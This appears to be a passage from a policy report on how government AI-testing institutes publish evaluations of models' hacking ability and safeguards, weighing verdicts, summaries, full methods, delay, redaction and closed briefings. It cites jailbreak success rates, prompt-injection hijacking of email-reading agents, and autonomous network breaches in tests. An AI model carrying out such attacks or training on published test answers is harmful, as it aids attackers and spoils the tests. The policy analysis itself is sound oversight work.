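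Public reports also help people judge what companies claim about their competitors. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. CAISSI had already published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). No recent CAISSI report lets readers check what Anthropic or OpenAI claim about their own models in the same way.

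Buyers need that information as well. A company planning to let an AI agent read its customers' emails will want to know how easily a hidden instruction could hijack it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist such hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models. CAISI has published no equivalent report on the latest Claude or GPT model, so for those the buyer has to rely on the developer, AISI or a private tester.

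The strongest argument for openness is that it makes officials answerable. If CAISSI had published its tests of Fable's safeguards before the Commerce Department blocked the model, the department would have had to explain why it disagreed. The public knows about those tests mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing them favourably. Publication can also reveal lapses by the testers. AISI's own report on the July incident showed that nobody at the institute had been watching the test.

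Publishing only some results weakens this check. Readers of CAISI's recent reports learn about the weak safeguards of Chinese models and almost nothing about those of American ones. American models may well have better safeguards, but readers can't tell that from these reports, even if each one is accurate. The same problem would arise if CAISI published its findings on one American developer and not on another. Selective publication could also affect investors once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because an official who knew of a bad, unpublished result would have information that could move the share price.

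### One result at four levels

A government agency can publish part of a test result. Suppose an agency tests a hypothetical model, Model M, and finds that it breached a hardened network in every run. The agency could release the result at any of four levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | What the agency releases | Who gains | What risk this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Model M exceeds our threshold for hacking ability." | Officials and large customers, who know to ask for more | Very little from one verdict, though many together may reveal a secret threshold |
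| Summary | "With its safeguards off and no human help, Model M took control of a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs. Nobody was defending the network." | Security managers, legislators and the public | Criminals learn that the model is worth stealing or jailbreaking |
| Detailed results | Token limits, time and cost per run, the scores of other named models, the kinds of protection on the network, and known faults in the test | Researchers, insurers and other governments' testers | Attackers can estimate what an attack would cost, and developers learn which skills the test rewards |
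| Full methods | A working copy of the network, the model's exact instructions and tools, and complete records of its attacks | Anyone who wants to repeat the test | Attackers get methods they can reuse, and later models may train on the answers |

A verdict on whether a model exceeds a threshold can easily mislead readers, even though it sounds safe to publish. A bare "pass" would be worse, because a model that passes a hacking test is dangerous while one that passes a safeguards test is reassuring. A series of verdicts would also soon reveal roughly where the threshold is. If a model that scores 58 on a public benchmark falls below the threshold and one that scores 61 exceeds it, a developer can guess the approximate threshold and try to stay under it.

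The summary adds the number of runs and the fact that nobody was defending the network. Without the number, "every run" could mean three. At 95 percent confidence, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 percent, less than half the minimum for 12 out of 12. A newspaper might reasonably report that no company was safe if the summary didn't mention that the network was undefended.

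Criminals learn something from the summary, but they can't use the version of the model that the agency tested, which had its safeguards turned off. They would have to steal it or find a jailbreak, and people already try both with the leading models. For a model already on sale, the benefit to defenders seems much larger than the risk.

Publishing detailed results is the best default for hacking tests of released models. AISI's publication on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came close to this level of detail. It gave the cost of a typical run and listed the test's faults, including the misconfigured router. Omitting the router would have made the result look stronger than it was. The cost figure could interest attackers, but defenders need it more, to decide which risks are still acceptable.

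Full methods should go first to other government institutes and to researchers the agency has vetted, who can repeat the test without making it public. Even then, somebody has to look through the records for material too dangerous to share. If each of the 12 runs used 73 million tokens, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the records would reflect about 880 million tokens of reading and writing, too much for anyone to check by hand. AISI has released a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely, and similar software could help with this review.

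An agency could eventually publish a network that every new model beats, because it would have little value left as a test. The agency would first have to make sure that the recorded attacks no longer worked on real systems. Biological tests need more caution at every level of detail. Even a summary may reveal too much if it identifies which step in making a pathogen the model solved, and the full methods might never be safe to release.

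### Delay, redaction and closed briefings

Delaying publication is useful when the danger is temporary. If Model M's testers find an easy way around its filters, they can withhold that finding until the developer has fixed the filters. They can publish the hacking result on the day of release, because waiting for a repair would achieve little.

Reviewing a report can be quick. CAISSI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it nine days later. CAISSI and AISI published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after the model became available and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This gave defenders a little notice before attackers could run the model on their own computers.

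A long delay can make a warning useless, because open-weight models follow closely behind the most capable closed ones. If an agency held back its results on a closed model for six months, an equally capable open model might already be available when companies read them. Defenders would then have lacked the information for most of the time they had to prepare.

An agency has to publish good and bad results on the same schedule. If it published every reassuring result within 30 days and held back the alarming ones, readers would soon learn to treat silence as a warning. They would sometimes be wrong, because a report can be late for ordinary reasons. Setting a fixed date for publishing at least a summary of every test would avoid this.

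Redaction works better when the agency gives a reason for each cut. The Freedom of Information Act already requires American agencies to identify the legal exemption behind each deletion. A testing body could use a few plain labels, such as "unfixed weakness", "weapons information", "trade secret" and "test material", none of which would let it remove a whole result because the developer disliked it. For Model M, it might remove the name of an unpatched program, label the cut "unfixed weakness" and set a date for reviewing the decision.

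Removing names is a weak form of redaction. The Kimi K3 report does not name the American models in its text, but it says that the most capable models had completed The Last Ones in six and seven of 10 attempts. AISI had already reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times, so a reader of both reports can probably identify one of the models. Such redaction makes a report harder for ordinary readers to use and barely slows down a well-informed rival or spy.

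Some findings will still be too sensitive to publish, such as a working method for making a weapon or a result that depends on classified intelligence. Legislators can hear about these in closed briefings. The senators who wrote in August allowed for this by inviting the administration to add an annex to its answer if necessary. For Model M, a committee could receive the full, unredacted report and question the testers.

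Closed briefings have a serious weakness, because legislators who learn something alarming can't repeat it in public, and officials can choose what to tell them. Few members of Congress could tell if a test's token limit was too low. They would need staff with security clearances and technical training, and the right to hear from the testers without a White House official in the room. That right matters more now that CAISI's managers reportedly answer informally to the White House.

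A public list of completed evaluations would make it harder to omit a report unnoticed. It could give each model's name, the test dates, the type of test and whether a report exists, with unreleased models added after their launch. None of this information would help a hacker. If CAISI had kept such a list, nobody would have mistaken 40 completed evaluations for 40 published ones, and a senator could ask in open session about any missing report.
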